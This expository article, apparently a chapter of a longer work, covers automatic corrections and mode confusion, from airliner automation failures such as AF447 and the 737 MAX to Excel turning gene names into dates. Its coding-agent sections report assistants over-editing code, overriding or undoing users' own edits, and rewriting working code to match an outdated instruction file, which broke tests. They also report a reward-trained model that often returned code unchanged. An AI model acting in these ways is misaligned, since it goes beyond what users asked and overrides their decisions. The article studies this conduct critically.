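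*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) recreated this mistake in a simulator. Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in cloud with a head-up display, a glass screen that shows flight data in front of the outside view. They called out their autopilot settings, and an experimenter acting as copilot entered them. On the fourth approach, the experimenter secretly selected vertical speed instead of the angle.

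| Number of pilots | When they acted |
|---|---|
| 1 | Immediately, by asking for the right mode |
| 1 | After losing about 1,500 feet |
| 6 | After losing about 2,800 feet, some 500 feet above the ground |
| 4 | Not before hitting the ground |

Ten of the 12 thus acted too late or not at all, though every pilot noticed the steep descent and worried about it. Some asked for speed brakes or a shallower angle, still believing they were in the angle mode. Others hesitated because they thought the aircraft had to descend that steeply to hold the angle they had requested. Only one pilot, the one who reacted immediately, identified the wrong mode before the run ended. The pilots were watching the aircraft's behaviour, which did not by itself reveal the cause.

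The conditions made detection harder than on a real flight. None of the pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display, and the experimenters had deliberately focused their attention on finding the runway. The simulator had no ground-proximity warning, and a real copilot might have spoken up. The study is therefore better evidence of how people miss a wrong mode than of how often trained crews do.

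### Drivers with the wrong idea of the mode

Cars now have similar modes. Most owners in the insurance institute's lane-centring survey believed their system would keep helping while they steered, even when it would not. If such an owner steers around a pothole and then relaxes their grip, they may expect the car to hold the lane when it no longer will.

The survey measured beliefs, so it does not show how many drivers let go at the wrong moment. Drivers have a better chance than pilots of catching the error early, because a car without lane centring soon begins to drift. Mode confusion is different from over-trust. A driver who looks at a phone while lane centring is on may know which mode the car is in and still rely too much on the system.

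### Air France 447: a protection that went away

The A330's flight computers compare three airspeed readings, and they switch to alternate law if the readings disagree too much or if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in a second. On Flight 447, the iced-up probes triggered this switch. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, nose-up commands from the copilot at the controls had taken the aircraft outside the conditions in which it could fly safely.

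The cockpit screen showed the change of law as "PROT LOST", among many other messages that quickly replaced one another. No message identified the inconsistent airspeeds as the cause. The other copilot read out the change to alternate law, but the BEA thinks that the pilot at the controls may not have understood it. He may have held "the common belief that the aeroplane could not stall", in which case the stall warning would have made no sense to him.

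The stick gave him little help. In a conventional airliner, a pilot has to pull harder to hold altitude as the speed falls. In this form of alternate law, the A330 needs no extra pull, and with too little thrust it can slow to a stall without anyone touching the stick. Regulators had accepted this behaviour because the protections normally prevent a stall, but on Flight 447 the stall protection was gone.

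The pilot may have been confused about a second mode. His display had guidance bars showing how to steer, which vanished and came back several times. When they came back, they showed him how to steer for a vertical speed, and they called for him to keep the nose up. The BEA suggests that he followed them because he believed they would keep the aircraft at its cruising level.

Later, even the stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and the warning went silent. Lowering the nose could make the readings valid again and bring the warning back. At least twice, the pilot reacted by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

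Mode confusion is a plausible but unproven explanation, because the BEA had to infer the pilots' beliefs from recordings. The BEA lists the difficulty of understanding alternate law as one of six possible reasons why the crew did not act on the stall warning. A sensor failure (the blocked probes), a separate design fault (the misleading warning) and gaps in training also mattered. Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Knowing that the protection was gone would have given them a reason to believe the warning, but they would still have needed to recover from the stall.

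### The 737 MAX: a correction nobody had described

The Boeing 737 MAX crews could hardly have kept track of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because nobody had told them about it. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* quotes Indonesia's accident investigators, who found that the flight manual and crew training contained no information about MCAS. Boeing had added the system because the aircraft's new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack.

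The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how MCAS worked. When a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse this with the trim switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

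On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the captain kept control by countering each push with enough nose-up trim. He then handed over to the first officer, who trimmed too little. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds, but the aircraft kept descending. All 189 people on board died.

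Less than five months later, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The crew apparently used the cut-out switches that disconnect the electric trim, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls. Half a minute before impact, the electric trim was apparently working again, and MCAS soon pushed the nose down once more. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* counts four MCAS activations and describes how the crew became unable to oppose them.

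Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation from the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier control column. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the false reading also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response.

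On the flight before the Lion Air accident, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them that the aircraft was diving, and they noticed that it was trimming itself. They used the cut-out switches and flew on to Jakarta with manual trim. The lack of information about MCAS made the problem harder to diagnose, but a crew could stop MCAS without knowing that it existed.

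The Ethiopian accident is weaker evidence about the effects of secrecy. By then, the US regulator had ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to disconnect the electric trim with the cut-out switches and leave it disconnected for the rest of the flight. The accident is better evidence of the danger of letting a single sensor trigger such a powerful correction. Training played a part in the Lion Air crash, because the first officer's records showed earlier difficulty with checklists and aircraft handling. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes an investigator saying that the crash would not have happened if any one of nine contributing factors had been absent.

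### Making a correction noticeable

Sarter and Woods suggest signalling mode changes by sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are often busy. Similarly, lane-keeping already lets the driver feel its corrections through the steering wheel. In the MAX accidents, however, the pilots felt a heavy force on the column without understanding where it came from. The stick shaker, which also works by touch, was giving a false warning and added to the distraction. Force works best as a signal when only one system could be causing it and the user knows about that system.

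A visible announcement can show the cause, but people may not look at it. In Johnson and Pritchett's study, two displays showed the active mode, but only two pilots noticed, and only after they had acted. Six pilots suggested showing the mode on the head-up display, though three of the pilots worried about clutter. Reading messages also takes attention away from other tasks. On Flight 447, the second copilot spent time reading messages when he needed to monitor the flight path.

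One specific message can be more useful than several vague ones. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. By mistake, the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. The KNKT believes the crew of the preceding flight would probably have reported the message, and that the resulting maintenance check would have found the faulty sensor.

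A record made afterwards takes none of the user's attention during the correction, but it helps only with the next one. It also has to be complete. The captain of that preceding flight logged three alerts but left out the stick shaker and the unwanted trimming. He thought the shaker resulted from the airspeed problem. The accident archive BAAA lists the missing information as a contributing factor, because neither the engineers nor the next crew had it. An automatic record would not depend on the user's understanding of what happened. The aircraft's flight recorder already had data showing that the sensors disagreed, but the cockpit did not display the disagreement.

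Having fewer modes avoids the confusion without adding distraction. Sarter and Woods recommend it, but they acknowledge the pressure to add modes for different customers and flight conditions. In their study, pilots with less experience of automated cockpits often relied on one familiar mode, even when another would have worked better. Removing a stall protection's alternate mode would mean either letting the protection act on unreliable data or giving it up altogether. A smaller change is to make the modes easier to tell apart. Airbus altered the A320's display to show vertical speed with four digits, so that 3,200 feet per minute no longer looks like 3.2 degrees. Johnson and Pritchett used the original display, so their study does not show how much this helps.

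The machine could also ask before carrying out a command that seems wrong for the current mode. Sarter and Woods object that it would have to infer what the user intends, or else question almost every action and interrupt at the wrong times.

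## How much do coding assistants change beyond what was asked?

A programmer can see everything a coding assistant changed by opening a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old code and the new. The engineers who checked the Lion Air aircraft lacked such a complete record. But somebody has to read the diff, and over-editing, which means changing more than the request required, makes it longer.

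### What passing tests leave out

A needless rewrite takes up a reviewer's time and can remove undocumented design choices, such as two steps in an odd order that avoid a fault in another program. It can also change behaviour that no test covers. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a function recorded a computer's processor use and wrote each measurement on a separate line of a file. GPT-5.5 repaired the planted bugs but also made the function write all the measurements as a single list. The tests passed, but a program that reads the file line by line would probably break.

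Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a shared program, sometimes reject code that works. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites a study in which maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed a benchmark's tests. Some of those rejections may have been for reasons other than the size of the patch.

### Counting the excess

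To measure over-editing, a researcher has to know how small the repair could have been. Zhu and colleagues took correct solutions to 400 short Python problems and planted one or two small bugs in each, such as a reversed comparison or an off-by-one index. They kept a problem only if the buggy version failed its tests. Undoing the bugs is therefore a known minimal repair, and in half the problems it takes a single token (one name, number, operator or bracket).

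The distance $d$ between two versions is the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer version. The excess is

$$E=d(M,C)-d(G,C)$$

where $C$ is the damaged code, $G$ the correct original and $M$ the model's repair.

Suppose a function should return the first item of a list but contains the line `return items[1]`. Python counts from 0, so the repair is `return items[0]`. One of the five tokens changes, which gives a distance of 0.20. A model might instead write:

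```python
if not items:
    return None
return items[0]
```

This version has 11 tokens (leaving out line breaks and indentation) and takes seven edits, so its distance is 7/11, or 0.64, and its excess is 0.44. Given an empty list, the one-token repair stops with an error, while this version returns nothing. A programmer who relied on that error to notice a missing file would no longer get it.

The measure agrees well with people's judgement. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs, and when a majority preferred one as easier to review, it had the smaller excess 94.8% of the time. But a large excess isn't always a fault. In a check of 100 working repairs with high excess, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were reasonable alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

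### Ten extra words

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 model settings, counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two. The average excess was 0.195. About 27 needless tokens would produce that excess in a function of 110 tokens, the average length in the benchmark. They then added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. The excess fell in every setting, and the average dropped to 0.131, or about 17 needless tokens. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7%.

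| Model setting | Excess, plain request | Excess, ten words added | Passed, plain request | Passed, ten words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 0.070 | 0.056 | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| Grok 4.3, high reasoning | 0.097 | 0.048 | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.438 | 0.228 | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| Magistral Medium | 0.224 | 0.207 | 76.8% | 72.8% |

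It makes sense that a model that changes less also breaks less. But some of the gain in passing repairs probably comes from the benchmark, where the correct program usually differs from the damaged one by only a token or two. If a function's whole approach is wrong, the same ten words could keep a model from rewriting the function when it needs to.

The effect may also depend on the model and the task. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Olmo3 7B, a stricter prompt that listed what to leave alone, including names, control flow and error handling. Its edits became slightly smaller on code written by three other models, but larger on code written by a fourth and on code it had written itself. Goel and colleagues cite similar work on whole repositories (all the files that make up a program), where asking for small patches barely helped. Zhong and colleagues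 took the requested edits from real changes to Rust programs, where it is less obvious how much code needs to change than when one token is wrong.

### Reasoning, size and training

Letting a model reason for longer does not reliably make its edits smaller. GPT-5.5's excess was 0.299 with or without extended reasoning, but the model added more branches and nesting when it used extended reasoning. Grok 4.3 edited less when it reasoned. When the request included an instruction to preserve the code, DeepSeek V3.2 edited slightly more with reasoning than without. Larger models don't reliably edit less either. In one Qwen family, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

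How much a model changes seems to depend on who wrote the code. Zhong and colleagues had five models write the same functions and then edit each other's versions. The four models with openly available weights made smaller edits to their own code than to another model's in 14 of 16 pairings, though the difference was statistically significant in only seven. In one example, Olmo3 7B renamed a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td` while making an unrelated change. The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed no such preference. The study did not test code written by people, but if the pattern holds there, programmers with an unusual style would get the most unrequested changes.

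Training works better than reasoning or size. Zhu and colleagues first had a small Qwen model imitate minimal repairs. It then fixed 93.2% of the kinds of bug it had trained on, but only 45.8% of other kinds. Reinforcement learning did much better. The model tried out repairs, and a program scored each one:

$$r=\begin{cases}0.1-E & \text{if the repair passes the tests}\\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

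The model trained this way fixed 78.2% of the unfamiliar kinds of bug with an excess of 0.050, and it kept its general coding ability. This scoring ranks a working repair with an excess above 0.3 below one that doesn't work at all. That is a strong judgement about what users want, and someone whose website is down would probably disagree.

Rewarding small edits can also lead a model to do too little. Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B with a reward that multiplied a score for small edits by a score for passing tests. Its edits shrank by half or more, and it passed more tests on other models' code. But in about a fifth of cases it returned the code unchanged, and when it changed a name, it often failed to update the rest of the function to match.

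### Eighteen models on real repositories

Goel and colleagues studied agents, which search a repository, edit its files and run its tests on their own. They collected 7,660 successful patches that 18 models produced with GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. All three researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Most of the patches solve tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, each with the developers' own patch.

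The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but outside test files the ratio was only 1.09. Of the edits that the task did not need or that the tests could not grade, 61% were to tests, 21% to code and 13% to documentation. The rest were comments and formatting.

The researchers divided each patch into units (blocks of neighbouring changed lines), then removed one unit at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the unit as unneeded. On average, 11% of the code units in an agent's patch were unneeded. This figure is low partly because removing the only unit in a patch brings the bug back, so single-unit patches always count as fully needed. In patches with two or more code units, about 25% of the units were unneeded.

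The developers' patches contained 13.6% unneeded code, slightly more than the agents' patches. Because tests can miss changes in behaviour, the researchers added a stricter check. A language model wrote inputs for the code, and the researchers compared how the program behaved with the unit, without it, and with the developer's patch. They now counted a unit as needed if removing it made the program behave less like the developer's version.

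| What makes a code unit needed | Unneeded, agents | Unneeded, developers |
|---|---|---|
| A task test fails without it | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| A test fails, or behaviour departs from the developer's patch | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| A test fails, or behaviour changes in any way | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The second row reverses the comparison, but it also favours the developers, because the check compares a developer's unit with the patch that contains it. Any developer's unit that affects behaviour on the chosen inputs passes automatically, while an agent's unit has to match somebody else's decisions. The table therefore doesn't show whether agents or developers write more superfluous code.

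Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini left 1.23. Reviewers can't assume these units are harmless, because 89% of those the researchers probed changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error on inputs the tests did not cover.

The agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix, and almost none of it was left over from debugging, so removing it afterwards is difficult. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every block of their own patches and drop any they couldn't justify, the models found only 35.5% of the unneeded units, and about a third of what they dropped was needed.

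### Why the two studies differ

Zhu and colleagues measure distance from one known repair, so they count a different but equally good fix as excess. Goel and colleagues count a fix as needed if the tests fail without it, however it is written. But they test whole blocks of changed lines. If the 60 lines in GPT-5.4's off-by-one repair formed one continuous block, removing it would bring the bug back, so the method would count all 60 lines as needed. The same patch can therefore score badly on the first measure and perfectly on the second.

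The tasks also differ. An agent working on a real problem in a large project has to find out what is wrong, and the smallest fix may run to many lines. The tasks in DeepSWE, the second benchmark in Goel and colleagues' study, are mostly new features. Code made up 58% of the extra edits on that benchmark, and models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

Together, the studies suggest that models often rewrite too much when only a tiny repair is needed, and that on larger jobs most of the extra volume is tests and documentation, with a smaller amount of unneeded code. Anyone who asks for a one-line fix should expect excessive rewriting, and adding the ten extra words is an easy precaution.

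### Is an unrequested test an override?

An added test leaves the requested fix in place and does not change what the program does, and the user can delete it without touching anything else. In those respects it is not an override. The empty-list check in the earlier example is closer to one, because it replaces the function's behaviour on some inputs with behaviour the assistant chose.

Many of the added tests are useful, too. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in patched code from 271 tasks. The agents' new tests caught 68.1% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

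But a test also specifies how the program should behave. If an agent adds an unrequested check and then a test for it, whoever later removes the check will see the test fail and may conclude that the check was there for a reason. In a simulation of automatic clean-up, the agents' own tests protected 22.7% of the unneeded code units from removal. And if the user said "change only this function", adding a test file departs from the command, however good the tests are.

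### When the user edits the code too

Programmers sometimes change code while an agent works. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, analysed records of real coding sessions and found that 59% contained changes by the user. They then tested how agents respond when such a change conflicts with the task. While an agent worked on one of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, a simulated user changed about seven lines of relevant code so that the correct fix would no longer pass the tests. The agent received a message about the change. If it came back to that code, the user could repeat the edit, up to three times in all.

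Across nine models, the share of solved tasks fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Interruption alone does not explain the drop, because small edits that did not conflict with the task changed the average for seven of the models by only 0.1 points. Announcing the edit did not consistently help. MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5 points when the code changed silently and 12 when a message announced the change.

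The researchers examined runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved undisturbed, and in 63.3% of them the agent had left the user's conflicting code in place. Claude Opus 4.8 revised or removed the user's edit in 79.3% of its failed runs, while MiniMax M2.5 did so in 15.4%. Models that challenged the edit more often tended to lose less. In a separate sample that included successful runs, GPT-5.5 acted against the user's last edit 90% of the time.

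This benchmark rewards agents for overriding the user. Its simulated user is always wrong, and an agent that kept the edit and explained the conflict would still fail the tests. In a real session, a user who changes the code partway through may have changed their mind about the goal, and then the 90% would be alarming. Tan and colleagues recognise this and suggest also training agents on helpful, incomplete and ambiguous edits, so that they don't automatically accept or undo edits.

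### When the instructions are out of date

Many projects contain an instruction file that tells coding agents which conventions to follow. Teams often forget to update it when the code changes, which leaves the agent with conflicting evidence of what the team wants. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects with this conflict. In one, the instruction was to use `print` for messages, but all the existing code used a logging system. Two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, added a feature to each project twice.

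The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in only 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, usually after following the file, while Codex CLI mentioned it in two of its 80. Codex also rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. This is a severe form of over-editing, although the agent had a written instruction for every change.

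Xu and Wu think the agents obey the file because it reaches the model as an instruction, whereas the code arrives as tool output. Models learn to rank instructions above tool output so that hostile text in a web page or file can't take control of them. The researchers then added one sentence to the user's settings telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report each disagreement. Agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, rewrote nothing, and passed all the tests.

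The sentence works because it specifies which source the agent should believe, and in all 40 projects the file was outdated. A team that has just decided to replace its logging system would update the file first, and the same sentence would lead agents to keep writing code for the old system. Reporting the disagreement helps in both situations because the user can correct whichever source is wrong.

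### Stopping where the user has a decision to make

An assistant could also avoid unwanted changes by writing less. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a code-completion assistant to write only what the programmer would predictably have typed and to stop before the next real choice. They call the method Empower, after empowerment, the influence a person's actions have on the future. Typing predictable text gives a programmer little of this influence, so the programmer loses little when the assistant does it instead.

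The method starts from finished programs and needs no ratings from users. It cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how likely the author's next tokens were, given only the text so far. It then selects the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold:

$$i^{*}=\max\{\,i:\ P(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid\text{text so far})>2^{-\eta}\,\}$$

The assistant trains on that continuation and learns to stop where it ends. A larger $\eta$ lowers the threshold and produces longer suggestions. Suppose that the text so far ends with `for i in range(` and that the author continued as follows, with invented probabilities:

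| Next piece of the program | Probability of this piece | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| `len(` | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| `scores` | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| `)):` | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| `total` | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| `+=` | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| `scores[i]` | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| `count` (on the next line) | 0.20 | 0.04 |

In tests with simulated programmers, Ellis and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.32, which puts the threshold at about 0.80. The continuation ends after the first line of the loop, so the programmer decides what the loop should do. For their study with people, they set $\eta$ to 4, which lowers the threshold to about 0.06, because participants in a pilot tended to prefer that version. At this setting the assistant would also make the loop add up the scores, although the programmer might have wanted the highest score.

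Eighteen people worked on a Python problem, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was Empower, and the other was the same model without the extra training and with suggestions limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. Most participants (78%) said they would rather use Empower (p = 0.015). Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, and they later deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower.

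These results favour shorter and rarer suggestions, but they don't show that people specifically liked suggestions that stop at decisions, because the other assistant wasn't trained on when to stop. The simulations are better evidence on that point, and in them Empower led to more correct programs than training on continuations of a fixed or random length did. But both the training programs and the simulated programmers came from language models, and every task was a competition-style puzzle.

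### Predictable, but not always wanted

During training, the predictable text is what the author actually wrote, but in use the assistant has only its own prediction. Participants rejected more than nine in ten of Empower's suggestions. The loose threshold explains some of this, but even a strict one allows errors. If the estimates are accurate, a continuation with a probability of 0.80 is wrong for one programmer in five, which falls well short of the dominance test.

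The errors will also be more common in some kinds of code than in others. If a programmer makes the uncommon but deliberate choice to start a loop at the second item because the first is a heading, an assistant trained on thousands of ordinary loops will suggest starting at the first. Common bugs are predictable too, and so are some choices that deserve thought, such as storing money as decimal fractions, which can introduce rounding errors. A low-probability token is a reasonable sign that the programmer has a decision to make, but there may also be one where the token's probability is high.

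This matters little for code completion, because a suggestion changes nothing until the programmer accepts it, and ignoring one takes only a moment. Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to agents that notice when a person's next action is predictable and do it for them. A person who wanted something unusual would then have to spot the action and undo it.

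## What should a language model do when the user's words look like a mistake?

Empower waits for the programmer's approval, but some programs correct the text first and leave the user to notice the change. The earliest did this decades before language models existed.

### Do what I mean

In the 1960s, Warren Teitelman wrote a package for the programming language Lisp called "Do What I Mean", or DWIM, which later became part of the Interlisp programming environment. The *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual starts by observing that another Lisp programmer could correct a surprisingly large share of users' errors "without any information about the purpose of the program". This observation is also the argument for constraint-only intervention, applied here to typing.

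DWIM acts only when Lisp would otherwise stop at a name it doesn't recognise. If a user types `PRETTYPRNT`, DWIM searches the functions this user often calls, finds `PRETTYPRINT`, prints the corrected name and runs it. In a longer example, a factorial function contains two misspelled names, a 0 and a 9 typed without Shift where parentheses were meant, and one parenthesis too many. When the user asks for the factorial of 3, DWIM repairs all five errors and returns 6. It also repairs the stored function, so the same errors don't come back.

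Users can choose how much freedom to give DWIM. In trusting mode, it makes most corrections at once and reports them. In cautious mode, the initial setting, it asks before changing a stored function, but usually goes ahead if the user doesn't answer within a set time. The user can stop the countdown by pressing the space bar. Even in trusting mode, DWIM asks before making some riskier repairs to stored functions, such as turning a 9 into a parenthesis.

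The manual argues that a wrong correction does no harm unless it destroys data before the user can interrupt, and reports that this had not yet happened. Otherwise, the user can undo the change and make the right one, and would have had to step in anyway because the program had already failed.

This is close to the dominance test, with a stopped program as the alternative. But it assumes that the user will notice a wrong guess. If DWIM picks the wrong function and the program finishes with a plausible number, the user never sees the error message that would have prompted them to check. The book *Lisp in Small Pieces*, which Daly (2023) quotes in *DWIM reference in Lisp In Small Pieces*, calls such leniency dangerous because it hides errors that would otherwise be easy to detect. Medley for the Novice's *Medley Forgiveness*, an introduction to a later version of Interlisp, gives an example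 in which Lisp doesn't recognise a function called `MY-FUNCTION`, so DWIM may take the hyphen for a minus sign and try to subtract `FUNCTION` from `MY`. Critics joked that DWIM stood for "Do What Teitelman Means", because they thought he had tuned it to his own typing mistakes.

### How a spelling corrector decides

A misspelled word often has several possible corrections. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, describe the standard way to choose. The program treats the typed string $x$ as a distorted copy of an intended word $w$, and picks

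$$\hat w=\arg\max_{w}\ P(x\mid w)\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is how common the word is, and $P(x\mid w)$ is how often someone who means $w$ types $x$. The robot arm that guessed between a cup and a canteen used the same rule. For the string "acress", three of the candidates are:

| Intended word | Typing error | Chance of the error | Frequency of the word | Product × 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | e instead of o | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.8 |
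| actress | t left out | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.7 |
| access | r instead of c | 0.000000209 | 0.0000916 | 0.019 |

Suppose a spelling program must correct "acress" to either "actress" or "across". Leaving out the t is about 13 times as likely an error as typing e for o, but "across" is about 13 times as common as "actress", and the program narrowly chooses "across". The writer meant "actress", in the phrase "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour". Once the program takes the words on either side into account, "actress" becomes well over a hundred times as likely as "across", even before it considers how likely each typing error is.

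"Acress" must be a mistake because it is not a word. But Jurafsky and Martin cite estimates that 25% to 40% of spelling errors produce another real word, and a real word may be what the writer meant. Their example is "two of thew", where "thew" is a rare word for muscular strength. If the writer is assumed to mistype one word in 20, the model rates "the" about 35 times as likely as "thew". But the answer depends on that assumed error rate. With the other figures unchanged, the program should keep "thew" if the rate is below about one word in 670.

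A corrector that always picks the likelier word tends to replace rare words, such as names, with common ones. More careful programs therefore require a margin:

$$\log P(w\mid x)-\log P(x\mid x)>\theta$$

$P(x\mid x)$ is the probability that the writer meant what they typed, and a higher threshold $\theta$ leaves more odd words alone. Some programs also leave numbers and single letters unchanged, or learn a word after the user rejects a correction of it. A second program often decides whether to change the word or only underline it.

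### Genes that became dates

Geneticists used to call two human genes *SEPT1* and *MARCH1*, names that Microsoft Excel converts to dates. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) found that Excel and Google Sheets converted gene names whether the researchers typed them, pasted them or opened them in a text file. The free spreadsheet programs LibreOffice and Gnumeric did not change them.

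*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) reported such errors in 704 of 3,597 papers with Excel gene lists, or 19.6%, across 18 journals. Abeysooriya and colleagues later found them in 3,436 of 11,117 papers from 2014 to 2020, or 30.9%. The problem had not necessarily grown, because the second search covered far more journals and also caught gene names converted to five-digit numbers, the form in which spreadsheets store dates. Within those seven years the share hardly changed, from 30.1% to 31.4%, although the 2016 paper had received plenty of attention.

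A paper counts as affected if even one gene name in a list of thousands has turned into a date, so the share of damaged names is far smaller than the share of affected papers. Some scientists argue that the errors rarely matter for a paper's conclusions. Abeysooriya and colleagues see them as a symptom of a bigger problem with spreadsheets, which let errors into large files silently and make them very hard to find.

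The conversion can also destroy information. *MARC1* and *MARCH1* are different genes, and both can end up as "Mar-01". *Gene Updater*, a tool that restores gene names, could not repair such entries unless another column described the gene, according to its paper. The tool repaired 78.6% of the affected files.

Excel converts "Sept 1" to a date, which is a sensible guess about what most people who type it mean. For somebody pasting in a list of genes, the guess is wrong every time. The rest of the column would usually show whether the user means a date or a gene, but Excel ignores it when converting.

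Geneticists changed their gene names before the software changed. *The importance of being the HGNC* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the committee that names human genes gave 27 of them new symbols because Excel was converting the old ones to dates. *MARCH1*, for example, became *MARCHF1*. Users could have prevented the conversion by formatting their cells as text beforehand, but many had tens of thousands of genes and didn't know it was happening. Renaming human genes solves only part of the problem. When Abeysooriya and colleagues put gene names from plants, animals, fungi and other organisms into Excel, it converted 1,544 of them. The conversions also depend on the software's language. One paper listed the gene *TAMM41* as "Jan-41", apparently because the Finnish for January is *tammikuu*.

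*Gene Updater* checked papers from June 2022, after the renaming, and found date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene names (34.6%). This doesn't show that the renaming failed, because the study counted files instead of papers, used a small sample, and chose journals from a website that tracks these errors.

Microsoft eventually let users switch off several kinds of conversion, including the one from letters and numbers to dates (Fifadra 2023, *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*). Excel can also warn users before it converts numbers in certain files. But the company left the defaults as they were (Microsoft, *Control data conversions in Excel*), and the help page *Set automatic data conversions* still describes conversion as automatic unless the user changes the setting. The option therefore doesn't help the people who caused most of the errors, because they didn't know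 about the conversion.

Several users commented under the announcement that Excel kept converting their data with every box unticked. Satisfied users seldom post such comments, and some of the complaints are about how Excel displays long numbers rather than changes to the stored values. But others report lost data, and Fifadra acknowledged that the settings have no effect while a macro (a recorded series of commands) is running.

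### Prompts that users did not write

Language models can rewrite whole requests. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 3, the developer version first passed each prompt through the language model GPT-4 by default. GPT-4 typically added detail or rephrased the prompt, and the user did not see the new wording.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how DALL-E 3's rewriting of prompts affected people who knew exactly what they wanted. The researchers gave 1,893 people a target image and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by describing it, with a bonus for the best. They randomly assigned each person to the older DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3 with rewriting, or to DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt alone. A separate neural network scored how similar each result was to the target.

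| Model | Gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, prompts mostly left alone | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3, prompts rewritten | 0.0069 |

Having GPT-4 rewrite people's prompts removed 58% of the better model's benefit (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The whole benefit was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

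The true loss may be a little larger, because the hidden instruction reduced the rewriting without stopping it. But the task was about as unfavourable to rewriting as a task can be. Someone who types "a dog on a beach" and wants something pretty may be glad of the extra detail. Jahani and colleagues make the same point, and blame the mismatch between the purpose of the rewriting and the user's goal rather than automation itself.

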